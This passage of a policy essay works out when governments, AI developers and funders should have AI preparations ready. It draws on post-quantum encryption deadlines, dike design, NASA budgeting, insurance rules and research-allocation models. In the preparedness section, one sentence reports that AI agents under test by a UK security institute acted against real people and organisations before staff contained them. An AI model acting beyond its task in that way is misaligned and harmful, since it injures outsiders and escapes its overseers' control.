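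The same sum applies to AI when products made before a rule takes effect stay in use afterwards. Suppose a law requiring a security feature in AI chips takes three years to pass and apply, and chips sold before then stay in use for another five. In the running example, a planner who counts only the three-year lead time would see a 17% chance that the milestone arrives too soon. Counting all eight years, until the unprotected chips are out of use, raises that chance to 46%.

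### The deadlines for new encryption

Governments have had to turn the survey's spread of dates into single deadlines. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, covers the federal government's most valuable and highest-impact systems, except national security systems, which have separate rules. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for national security systems and for Google. The consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) gives the Canadian and European dates in a review of the survey with the same title.

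| Who | What has to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Its own encryption | 2029 |
| US agencies' most important systems | Setting up secret keys | End of 2030 |
| US agencies' most important systems | Digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| EU operators of critical infrastructure | Full transition | End of 2030 |
| Canadian federal departments | High-priority systems | End of 2031 |

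Otto describes 2030 as the deadline for the whole federal transition, but the order applies it only to the most important systems and, through a proposed rule, to contractors.

The survey's averages suggest that the main American deadline, 2030, falls roughly between the 5th and 17th percentiles. A lognormal curve through the two low readings gives a 5% chance of a code-breaking machine within five years, and one through the two high readings gives 17%. By the cost-ratio rule, that range suits someone who thinks being a year late is between 5 and 19 times as bad as being a year early.

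This way of reading a deadline fits digital signatures better than secrets. A forger needs the quantum computer while people still trust the old signatures, so *x* is close to zero for most signatures. That may be why the order allows an extra year for signatures, until the end of 2031, by which time the chance of a code-breaking machine is 9% on one of the same two curves and 24% on the other. But a message sent just before the end of 2030 that must stay secret for ten years is exposed if the machine arrives by the end of 2040, and the chance of that is 51–70%, according to the survey. The deadline for signatures is therefore probably early enough, but the deadline for secret keys is more likely than not too late for a ten-year secret. Officials probably chose 2030 because a faster switch looked impossible, not because they thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

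The forecast behind these dates is not very reliable. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) had put the ten-year chance at 19–34%, so it rose by about half in a year. Ivezic points out that the panel had shrunk from 37 experts to 26 in two years and that one of its probability bands ran from 30% to 70%, so two or three people changing bands could move the average noticeably. None of the 26 respondents was based in China. Thirteen of them gave a ten-year chance of roughly 50% or more, while seven gave 5% or less.

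Ivezic also thinks the survey covers the wrong milestone. It forecasts when RSA-2048, a common form of encryption based on prime factors, will be broken. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is also widely used, needs only about half as many quantum bits to break, so an organisation that relies on it could be setting its deadline by a forecast of a later event. Ivezic would rather track the engineering directly. In the weeks after the survey closed, several papers sharply cut the estimated size of the quantum computer required.

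Even so, Ivezic argues that it hardly matters whether the ten-year chance is 28% or 49%, because both are far above the level at which a company should act. This is right about whether to start, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend to finish in 2029 instead of 2031.

In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their switch, after AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that the government saw no immediate and widespread threat. Days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. The company had not found a practical way to break them, but it said the work lowered its long-term confidence in them. The NSA left both standards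 in place.

An organisation that switches early may therefore install something that later proves weak. The readiness rule leaves out this risk, since it assumes that a preparation works once finished. According to Otto, the NSA stressed in its guidance that being able to replace encryption matters as much as its strength. The problem is worse for AI, because no alignment method is yet as well tested as the new encryption. A ministry that prepares early should favour preparations it can adapt later, such as trained staff and general powers, over a detailed rulebook for today's models.

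### Dikes, space missions and insurers

The Dutch have based their flood defences on an explicit comparison of costs. After a storm surge killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government's Delta Committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high to build the sea dikes. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), van Dantzig added the cost of raising a dike to the expected losses from future floods and looked for the height with the lowest total.

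In a simplified version, raising a dike costs *k* per metre, a flood costs *V*, the discount rate is *r*, and the yearly chance of a flood falls with the added height *h* as p₀e^(−αh). The total cost is

k h + (V/r) p₀ e^(−αh),

and it is smallest when the yearly chance of a flood equals

r k / (α V).

Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra metre of dike height costs €100 million and cuts the chance of a flood tenfold, which makes α about 2.3. If a flood would cost €50 billion and the discount rate is 3%, the best yearly chance of a flood is about 1 in 38,000. The Delta Committee chose dikes for the densely populated centre of Holland that could withstand a water level expected once in 10,000 years, and accepted lower standards elsewhere. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a separate standard for each stretch of dike, with the aim that by 2050 nobody living behind one has more than a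 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

Since 2009, NASA's policy has been to give larger projects a budget and a finishing date that they have a 70% chance of meeting both, although senior managers can approve a lower chance if they record their reasons. The policy followed a long history of late and overspent missions. By the cost-ratio rule, 70% is the right level if budgeting a dollar too little is 2.3 times as bad as budgeting a dollar too much. The level is probably not higher because money held in reserve for one mission cannot pay for another.

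The word "together" makes the standard stricter than it sounds. If cost and schedule were independent, a 70% chance of meeting each would mean only a 49% chance of meeting both. The same problem applies to an AI preparation with several parts. If it needs a law, a laboratory and a trained staff, and each has an independent 90% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three will be ready on time is 73%.

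NASA's rule also accounts for uncertainty in lead time, which the earlier calculations left out. In the running example, a project that takes exactly five years has a 69% chance of finishing before the milestone. If its duration is instead lognormal with a median of five years and a spread of 0.5, the chance is 68%, so the added uncertainty hardly matters. An optimistic schedule does more harm. If managers have only a 30% chance of finishing within the promised five years, the median duration is 6.5 years and the chance of finishing before the milestone falls to 60%.

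European insurers must hold enough capital for a 99.5% chance of meeting their obligations over the next year, which means that an insurer should fail no more than once in 200 years. The rule is part of Solvency II, a set of EU laws that took effect in 2016. An insurer can lose its licence if its capital falls below a second requirement, set at about 85%. Legislators could have demanded more capital, but insurers would have passed much of the cost on to customers, and the customers of a failed insurer can often get compensation or move to another insurer.

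### What carries over to AI

Percentages from different fields can be compared only if they cover the same period. A 0.5% chance of ruin each year amounts to a 9.5% chance over twenty years, and a flood that happens on average once in 10,000 years has about a 1% chance of happening in any one century.

| Decision | Chance of falling short | Period |
|---|---|---|
| California coastal trail (2018) | 17% | By the end of the project's life |
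| California coastal housing (2018) | 0.5% | By the end of the project's life |
| Dikes in the centre of Holland | About 1% | A century |
| NASA project | 30% | One project |
| European insurer | 9.5% | Twenty years |
| US switch to new encryption, signatures | About 9–24% | By the end of 2031 |
| US switch to new encryption, ten-year secrets | 51–70% | By the end of 2040 |

None of these fields deliberately plans by the median, which is some support for treating it as a poor default for AI. But their percentiles can't be applied directly to AI. If the ministry in the running example copied the 0.5% from coastal housing, it would have to be ready by June 2027. For work that takes five years, any date that early means starting now, so the exact percentile wouldn't matter. California's distinction between studying and building is more useful here. The ministry can work out what it would do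 if AI arrived in June 2027, even though it couldn't finish a programme by then.

The 0.5% is also a different kind of number from the chance of a flood, as the Ocean Protection Council warned in 2018. A "100-year flood" is one that historically happened in about one year in a hundred, whereas the sea-level probabilities describe what a set of climate models predicts, with experts' judgement supplying the part about the polar ice sheets. Dutch engineers had measurements, but had to extrapolate from less than a century of reliable records to a storm expected once in 10,000 years. AI timeline forecasts depend on judgement throughout, as the quantum survey does. A planner can reasonably use the 10th percentile of such a forecast, but the 0.5th is unlikely to mean much.

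Insurers and NASA can also spread their risks in a way that AI planners can't. If NASA runs ten independent missions at the 70% level, three of them will overrun on average, and the chance that all ten do is below 1 in 100,000. If a government plans ten AI preparations by the 10th percentile of the same forecast, one will be late on average. But because all ten depend on a single arrival date, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be late and a 90% chance that none will. If ten failures at once do more than ten times the harm of one, each preparation should be ready earlier than its own cost ratio suggests.

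The size of the loss also matters. When a dike or an insurer fails, people elsewhere can pay for repairs, but an AI catastrophe might leave nobody able to help. Under Van Dantzig's formula, a much larger loss requires only a small increase in dike height. In the invented example, a flood ten times as costly requires one more metre. A readiness date can't keep moving earlier in the same way, because nobody can be ready before today. Once the best readiness date is today, higher stakes are a reason to work faster or do more, but planning by an even earlier percentile changes nothing.

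Coastal planners also have little influence over the sea level they plan for. California cannot set the world's emissions, and even those make little difference to the sea level before 2050. Governments have more influence over when a useful quantum computer is built. On the day President Trump signed the order on new encryption, he signed another for a "national effort" to build such a computer, as Kelley reported in *Executive orders seek to hasten quantum computing—and guard against its use* (2026). If that effort succeeds, there will be less time to adopt the new encryption.

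With AI, a government could use the same influence to gain time. In the running example, a ministry that needs five years to prepare has a 31% chance of being too late. A slowdown that pushed every possible arrival date back by two years would cut that to 17%, as would finishing the work in three years. Unlike a dike builder, the ministry can therefore compare the cost of slowing AI down with the cost of preparing faster.

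## Preparedness: emergency plans, security and standing capacity

Preparedness means having protections in place before a dangerous AI system exists. It covers:

- *Developers' safety plans.* A company decides in advance which abilities would make its next models dangerous, how it will test for them, and which safeguards it will add once a model has them.
- *Security for model weights*, the files that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
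- *Government incident response*, meaning officials with the powers, contacts and practice to act when an AI system causes serious harm.
- *Evaluation capacity*, meaning staff and computers that let a government test the most advanced models itself. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that in Washington this function "largely doesn't exist".

Governments and companies can't improvise emergency plans, security or standing capacity once a crisis starts. According to the *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, its security team took about an hour in July 2026 to contain AI agents it had discovered acting against real people and organisations during a test, and could do so because the team already existed.

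### Colbourn's 10% deadline

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has proposed finishing this kind of work by the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. In *AGI x-risk timelines*, Colbourn (2022) argued that because everyone's life is at stake, forecasters should lead with that date instead of their median, and treat it as the deadline for solving alignment. Most people in effective altruism were then emphasising medians of 2050 to 2060, which seemed to leave decades to prepare. Colbourn said that a 10% chance of AGI within ten years should already count as "crunch time". Adapting a comparison from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, he said that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more than it was doing about AI.

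Colbourn (2026) restated the argument that January in *AI Risk timelines*, and now put the 10% date in 2026. He based this on a combined forecast from the sites Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi, whose 80% range for the arrival of AGI began in 2027, leaving about a 10% chance that it would arrive sooner. He had also changed what he wanted done by the deadline. He saw no prospect of solving alignment within the year, so he now called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

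### Objections to the deadline

One reader of the 2026 version checked what forecasters had been asked to predict in a Metaculus question on "weak AGI". To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test (people who chat with it can't tell it from a human), solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well in a school maths exam and learn an old video game in under 100 hours of play. The reader argued that a system could do all this without being dangerous. Colbourn answered that any single system with all four abilities would be general enough to do AI research, and would soon lead to superintelligence. The reader replied that the question doesn't rule out a model trained on just those four tasks. Colbourn accepted this, but said that nobody seemed to be training one.

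Colbourn said the most relevant test would be whether AI can do AI research as well as the best staff at the leading companies, but he feared that by the time anyone could confirm this, it might be too late to act. A planner who uses an earlier, harmless event instead has to allow for the time between that event and the dangerous system. If the dangerous system came two years after the event in the running example, the 10% date would move from the start of 2029 to the start of 2031.

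A ministry that times its emergency unit by an AGI forecast is more likely to set it up too late than too early, even if the forecast is right, because serious harm may come before AGI. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at leading AI companies expect a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

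Readers also disputed the probabilities. One put both the chance of AGI in 2026 and the chance of doom if it came below 10%. Another put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. Colbourn replied that his figure came from thousands of forecasters. In 2022 he had claimed a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. His main evidence was that Holden Karnofsky, a prominent figure in effective altruism, gave it more than a 10% chance within 14 years. A reader objected that Karnofsky's claim was a different one, and that one person's estimate is not a consensus. Another commenter reported that a 2019 survey put the chance of AGI by 2032 at around 8%.

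Colbourn conceded that such estimates are imprecise, and said that an estimate of 6% or 7% within ten years would not change his actions much. This supports a further objection, that 10% is only a convention. If he would do the same things at 6%, the deadline doesn't depend on when the forecast reaches 10%. A round number can still persuade people to stop planning by the median, but it doesn't justify choosing the 10th percentile over the 5th or the 2nd.

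### Comparing the deadline with the costs

Under the cost rule, the 10% date is right when being a year late is nine times as bad as being a year early. Colbourn gives no reason to think the ratio is nine. He is worried about extinction, which is a fixed loss, so the planner should use the hazard rate instead. If the stakes are as high as he believes, a cheap protection with a fair chance of working is worth having as soon as the yearly chance of arrival is a tiny fraction of 1%, which makes the 10% date too late for such protections.

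A treaty that stops AI development is different because far more is lost for each year it starts too early, since the world goes without whatever the AI would have provided. Someone who shares Colbourn's view of the stakes may still want the treaty today, but they would have to justify it by comparing the losses and estimating the chance that the treaty works, without using the 10% figure.

### A standing unit that costs $100 million a year

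Suppose a government can keep an emergency unit ready for $100 million a year, and the unit would prevent a one-off loss of $10 billion when the milestone arrives. (Both figures are invented.) By the hazard condition, the unit is worth having once the chance of arrival exceeds

$100 million / $10 billion = 1% a year.

The running example passes 1% in March 2027. The exact month means little because a lognormal curve's hazard rate always starts at zero, so the government should treat the answer as "now".

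Building the unit takes time, so suppose it could be ready at the start of 2029. Delaying it another year would save at most $100 million. If AI has not arrived by the start of 2029, the running example gives an 8.2% chance that it arrives during that year, so the delay would add an expected loss of about $820 million.

These sums are too generous because they assume that the unit always works. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the unit has a chance *k* of preventing the loss, the hazard rate has to exceed 1% divided by *k*.

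| Chance that the unit prevents the loss | Hazard rate needed | When the running example is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | From March 2027 |
| 50% | 2% | From May 2027 |
| 20% | 5% | From October 2027 until 2051 |
| 12.5% | 8% | From late 2028 until late 2034 |
| 10% | 10% | Never |

Cutting the unit's chance of success from 100% to 50% delays the best readiness date by less than two months. If the chance keeps falling, the unit abruptly becomes worthless between 12.5% and 10%. The government should therefore worry less about the exact date than about whether the unit would work. It could spend some of the first year's budget on finding out, for example by running exercises against a team that plays the attacker.

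The same column can account for doubt about whether the loss would happen. If the milestone has a 50% chance of causing the loss and the unit has a 40% chance of preventing it, the government should use the 20% row.

The chance of working that a unit needs to justify its cost also depends on how long the government commits to running it. The average wait for AI in the running example is 17.6 years, so a unit that has to run until AI arrives has an expected cost of $1.76 billion and needs about an 18% chance of working. A unit that closes after five years has an expected cost of about $430 million and a 31% chance of facing an arrival in that time, so it needs only a 14% chance of working. A fixed term is therefore the safer choice for a government that doubts its unit would be effective.

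The unit may also be worthwhile on a much later forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives AGI an outright chance of about 20% by 2039, or roughly 1.7% a year if spread evenly. On that forecast, the unit is worth its cost if it has at least about a 60% chance of working. Colbourn's first sceptical reader, who put both chances below 10%, would put the year's risk below 1%, just under the threshold for a unit that always works. The reader who gave AGI less than 1 chance in 10,000 by the end of 2035 should pay no more than about $100,000 a year for the unit. The government only needs to decide whether this last reader is right, even if the others disagree on a date.

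### Cheap measures and costly ones

Some preparations cost little and are easy to undo. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a series of crisis exercises at RAND to suggest playbooks for the US government, along with better biological surveillance and early warning. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security recommended contingency plans for AI risk scenarios, so that officials could act faster, and proper funding for the US government's AI evaluation centre (CNAS, 2025). If advanced AI arrives late, the playbooks will need updating, but the evaluation team will have done useful work testing ordinary models in the meantime.

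Other preparations use up something that is hard to replace. Staff on permanent alert get tired and leave. Backup systems for power and water cost a lot to build, and a company that moves most of its researchers to emergency safety work may lose its customers to a less careful rival. The table uses invented cost ratios to show how much the best dates can differ among preparations where each year of delay does more harm.

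| Measure | What is lost if AI comes late | Cost of a late year ÷ cost of an early year | Percentile | Readiness date in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playbooks, contact lists and rehearsals | Some staff time | 99 | 1st | August 2027 |
| Government evaluation team | Part of its salaries | 19 | 5th | Spring 2028 |
| Backup systems for power and water | Large building and upkeep costs | 3 | 25th | Early 2031 |
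| Most of a company's researchers on emergency safety work | Revenue, staff and market position | 1 | 50th | Start of 2036 |

A single government or company may therefore need to plan by several percentiles. If it applies the 10th percentile to everything, it will start the rehearsals too late and the emergency work too early.

Securing model weights doesn't fit the table, because a theft is a one-off loss and may matter well before AGI. In its advice to the White House, Anthropic (2025) said that individual AI systems were already worth billions of dollars, and that the theft of one leading model could seriously weaken American export controls. The relevant milestone for basic protection has therefore already passed. Only the much more expensive protection against the strongest attackers still depends on a forecast of how dangerous future models will be.

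Emergency effort that people can keep up only for a short time is especially hard to schedule. Suppose a team can work at full stretch for two years before it is exhausted. In the running example, if the team starts at the beginning of 2027, there is a 10% chance that AI arrives during those two years. The best two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, raise the chance to only 15%. With a distribution this wide, no choice of percentile makes AI likely to arrive during a two-year sprint. The team would do better to prepare for the sprint now and start it when there are clear signs that AI's arrival is close.

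A minister can lose credibility in the same way. In the running example, the first 10% deadline is the start of 2029. If it passes without an arrival and nobody learns anything else, the next date with a 10% chance is in spring 2030, and the one after that is in mid-2031. The chance that all three pass without an arrival is 73%. A minister who announces each one as the deadline will probably look wrong three times in under five years, even if the forecast is perfect. It would be more accurate, and easier to repeat, to say that the chance is about 8% a year and that the country is paying for protection against it.

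Many recent proposals avoid these problems by sticking to inexpensive measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) found that participants in its expert panels strongly agreed on "no-regrets" actions, which improve readiness without requiring a confident forecast. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan et al., 2026) calls its 23 recommendations "low-regret", which is more accurate because any preparation wastes some resources if it is never used.

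Some important measures are costly, which limits this approach, so it helps to separate acquiring an ability from using it. In July 2026, according to Fist and colleagues, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Building the capacity to slow that research costs far less than slowing it. A government can reasonably build it by the date at a very early percentile of the forecast and decide later whether to use it, much as California's developers study an extreme sea level without building for it.

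### What developers and governments plan for

Google DeepMind has published the clearest account of how a developer lets an uncertain forecast shape its safety plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They mean a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because it might come soon, they want an "anytime" approach, made up mainly of safeguards that the company can quickly add to its current way of building models, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and restricting access.

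The approach shortens the lead time, which makes the choice of percentile less important. In the running example, if work starts at the beginning of 2027, a safeguard that takes six months has less than a 1% chance of being too late, compared with 17% for one that takes three years. A company can also delay work on a six-month safeguard until it has a better idea of what the dangerous model will look like. DeepMind's framework allows for this by setting thresholds for dangerous abilities and using forecasts of when models will reach them to guide the preparation of safeguards.

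The drawback is that the plan leaves out slower research. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might give stronger guarantees, but doubt that these would be ready in time. Their approach also depends on progress being fairly smooth relative to the computing power and research effort that go into it, so that each generation of models gives some warning about the next. They accept that automated research could speed up progress and leave very little calendar time to react. In that case six months might be a long lead time, so they expect AI to take over more of the safety work.

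Anthropic gave the US government an earlier date but worded it in two ways. Its formal submission in March 2025 said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By this it meant systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through complex tasks for days or weeks. On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission as saying that it expects such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The difference matters a great deal to an official deciding whether to approve a five-year project, who would naturally take "could emerge as soon as" to describe an early percentile, perhaps the 10th, and "we expect" to describe something near the median.

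In its submission, Anthropic asked for government testing teams, secure computers for evaluations, faster security clearances and new standards for protecting model weights. Most of these would be worth having under either reading. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. That is a much larger commitment and would benefit Anthropic, so officials had more reason to ask how likely the early date was before agreeing.

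Curi reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately planning for a public backlash against AI after a catastrophe. Their planning includes worst-case exercises but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so it is weak evidence that the companies could contain the disaster itself. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable.

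Governments and their advisers have mostly avoided giving probabilities. In the RAND report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) call for a European preparedness plan and find it "plausible" that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. That finding is enough to justify a plan but not to decide how much to spend on it.

Britain has the most developed official planning assumption from 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for departments to use as a shared baseline. AI progress slows in two of them. In another two it continues, and AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The scenarios assume the British government does not intervene, which is the right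 assumption for a department deciding whether to intervene.

The office deliberately gives no likelihoods, so each department has to supply its own when it sets a budget. A rough estimate is enough for the $100 million unit. Running it from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 costs at most $400 million. If the $10 billion loss happens only in Take-Off, the unit is worth its cost when Take-Off has more than a 4% chance, or more than 8% if the unit works half the time. The running example gives a 24% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. A department that rejects the unit should be willing to say that Take-Off is less likely than these thresholds, or that the unit wouldn't work.

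By November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was speaking as if the fast scenario were a serious possibility. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he said that the world could be approaching a point at which AI improves itself with little or no human involvement, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Much of this money would be useful even if AI progress slowed, because schools and hospitals already need protection from cyberattacks. The value of testing the most advanced models depends more on the forecast, but a government would struggle to train testers within a year or two if progress accelerated, and it can cut the testing budget in that time if progress stalls.

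## Research priorities and funding

A research field or a large funder can work towards several arrival dates at once, whereas a ministry needs one readiness date for each preparation. Some researchers can build safeguards for a system arriving next year while others work on theory that will take fifteen years. The field has to decide how much effort to give each *arrival window*, a range of dates when AI might arrive. The first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the next few, so putting everyone on one window wastes effort, even if that window matters most.

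### The proportional rule

How far to spread the effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that when people are very unsure how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. Suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by about 33 percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by the same amount but takes ten times as much additional work.

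For each window *i*, let pᵢ be the chance that AI arrives in it, vᵢ the stakes and xᵢ the effort. With a total budget *B*, the field should

maximise Σ pᵢ vᵢ log(xᵢ), subject to Σ xᵢ = B.

An extra dollar for window *i* adds pᵢvᵢ/xᵢ. If that amount were larger in one window than in another, moving money between them would help, so at the best split it is the same everywhere. This gives

xᵢ = B × pᵢvᵢ / Σ pⱼvⱼ.

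Each window gets a share of the budget proportional to its probability times its stakes, which is its share of the stakes-weighted distribution. Using the risk of catastrophe as the stakes assumes that doubling the effort removes the same fraction of the risk in every window.

If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, for instance as xᵅ with α between 0 and 1, the shares become proportional to (pᵢvᵢ)^(1/(1 − α)). The table shows both versions for the four windows in the running example. The last column uses the weights of the pessimist who thinks early arrival is almost hopeless.

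| AI arrives | Logarithmic returns | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | Pessimist, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before early 2031 | 58% | 68% | 78% | 5% |
| Early 2031 to the end of 2035 | 29% | 25% | 19% | 12% |
| 2036 to late 2046 | 10% | 5% | 2% | 32% |
| After late 2046 | 4% | 1% | 0.3% | 52% |

As α approaches 1, returns hardly diminish and the whole budget goes to the window with the most at stake. Planning for a single window therefore makes sense only if the thousandth researcher is nearly as useful as the tenth.

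If returns are logarithmic, a field that gave each window a quarter of its budget, ignoring the stakes, would need 43% more money to do as much good as one that followed the first column. A field that gave the earliest window 97% and the others 1% each would need about 2.6 times as much money as the one that followed the first column.

Work for one window is often useful in others, but the rule assumes it never is. Suppose each dollar of work for the earliest window is also worth a fraction φ of a dollar in every later one. If the whole budget goes to the earliest window, the second still benefits from φ times that budget, so dedicated work for the second is worthwhile only if φ is below 29%. Otherwise, the field should put everything into the earliest window. For the pessimist, the threshold is 52%. The case for dividing effort therefore depends on work that quick research can't replace,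 such as negotiating a treaty or founding a new field.

### Work that can wait

The table divides the field's effort over the whole period, not this year's effort, and much of the work for late windows can wait.

Suppose the field has the same budget every year until late 2066, the running example's 90th percentile, and can do the work for a window at any time before that window closes. Under the split in the first column, the earliest window would get 23 years' worth of funding over those 40 years. But the field has only about four years' worth to spend before that window closes in early 2031, so all of it should go to the earliest window. Even the pessimist, who wants that window to have only 5% of the total, should give it nearly half of what the field spends before 2031. If the budget grows, the case for funding the earliest window first is stronger, because more money will be available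 later for the late windows.

Waiting also lets people learn which problems matter. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord used the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing this in advance. He thought research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much if done then rather than later, because people could easily choose the wrong problem or do work that others would have done anyway. He recommended spending the next decade on finding the right direction, improving skills and attracting people, and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades. His forecast is out of date, since it came from surveys that put human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for preparation has also passed, so by his schedule it is now time for research on specific risks.

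### Work that has to start early

Research that has to be done in sequence can't be put off. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. He was unsure how far ahead such research has to begin, because the business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most.

Founding a research field takes years. In his essay for Forethought, Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance" and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. A government that wanted their advice in 2026 could not have waited until 2024 to create the field. Taylor and MacAskill's Forethought note gives two more examples of work that takes years: building an AI safety community in China and supporting politicians in junior offices who may later hold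 senior ones.

In the running example, a project that takes ten years however many people work on it has a 46% chance of finishing before AI arrives if it starts at the beginning of 2027, and a 35% chance if it starts at the beginning of 2031. Waiting until 2031 saves the project's cost in the 24% of cases in which AI arrives before then, but it also cuts the expected benefit by 24%, so the project is no better value. By contrast, a two-year study whose results are meant for the 2040s loses nothing by starting in 2031.

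A funder that gets a proposal aimed at a late window should ask whether the work would be just as good if it began four years later. If so, the funder can keep the money for now. The little it spends today on late windows should go mostly to foundational theory, new fields and slow negotiations.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that comes "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with work for AI that comes "later", in the 50 years after that. In his first model, extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do. The value of a little extra work for soon (S), relative to later (L), is

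v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

Here *p* is the probability of each case, and *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, which is higher for the near future because people can foresee it better. The variable *r* is the total work each problem will ever receive if it proves to be the real one. It appears as 1/*r* because returns are logarithmic, so extra work is worth less where the total is larger.

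Eight researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the probabilities, and five estimated each of the other ratios. Their median answers gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. They thought AI was far less likely to come soon than later, but by their estimates extra work on the early case was still about three times as valuable, because the later case would receive ten times as much work.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone raises the total ever done on a problem by 1%, it stays 1% higher for good, so the benefit no longer depends on when the solution is needed. What matters then is *h*, the amount of work people have already done:

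v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

On this model, later work is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field should do more for early arrival. The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 when the lowest answers are combined and 153 when the highest are. He also warned that the results depended heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

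The probabilities are now badly out of date. In the running example, AI is about as likely to arrive before 2035 (46%) as in the following 50 years (49%), which raises the first ratio from 0.22 to 0.95 and the two answers to 14 and 2.8. But the amount of past work has also changed since 2015, when the researchers thought people had done three times as much for later arrival as for early arrival. If that proportion has reversed, the second model gives 0.32, and work that makes the field grow is worth three times as much when it is planned for later arrival. A shorter forecast is therefore not enough to show that early work is better.

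### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. With most of its features turned off, their model has three equations:

dM/dt = rM − x

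dR/dt = x^η

U = ∫₀^∞ p(t) / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt.

Money *M* earns interest at rate *r* and falls with spending *x*. Spending adds to a stock of research *R*, with diminishing returns set by η. The fraction in the third line is the chance of success if AGI arrives at time *t*, an S-shaped curve with steepness *l* and midpoint R₀. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximizes *U*, the overall chance of success.

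The full model has around 40 inputs. It adds spending on influence over AI developers. This influence fades with a half-life of about three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. In the model, old research also becomes less relevant over time, and the discount rate is 2% a year. The best guess for η is 0.3 for research, so doubling spending speeds up research by only 23%.

The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030.

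| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median forecast is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. Because the curve is S-shaped, a funder with decades to work on a hard problem does best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part. When Cook later treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are far below 35%, but above the estimated 3% at most that funders were spending.

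The forecasts and funding figures are out of date. The authors cited a Metaculus median of 2040 for AGI, and they estimated the available money partly from the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published. They also fitted lognormal curves that gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in the next few years, and one of them noted that a larger chance would justify spending faster at the start. They thought the model's biggest weakness was its poor representation of research funded by others.

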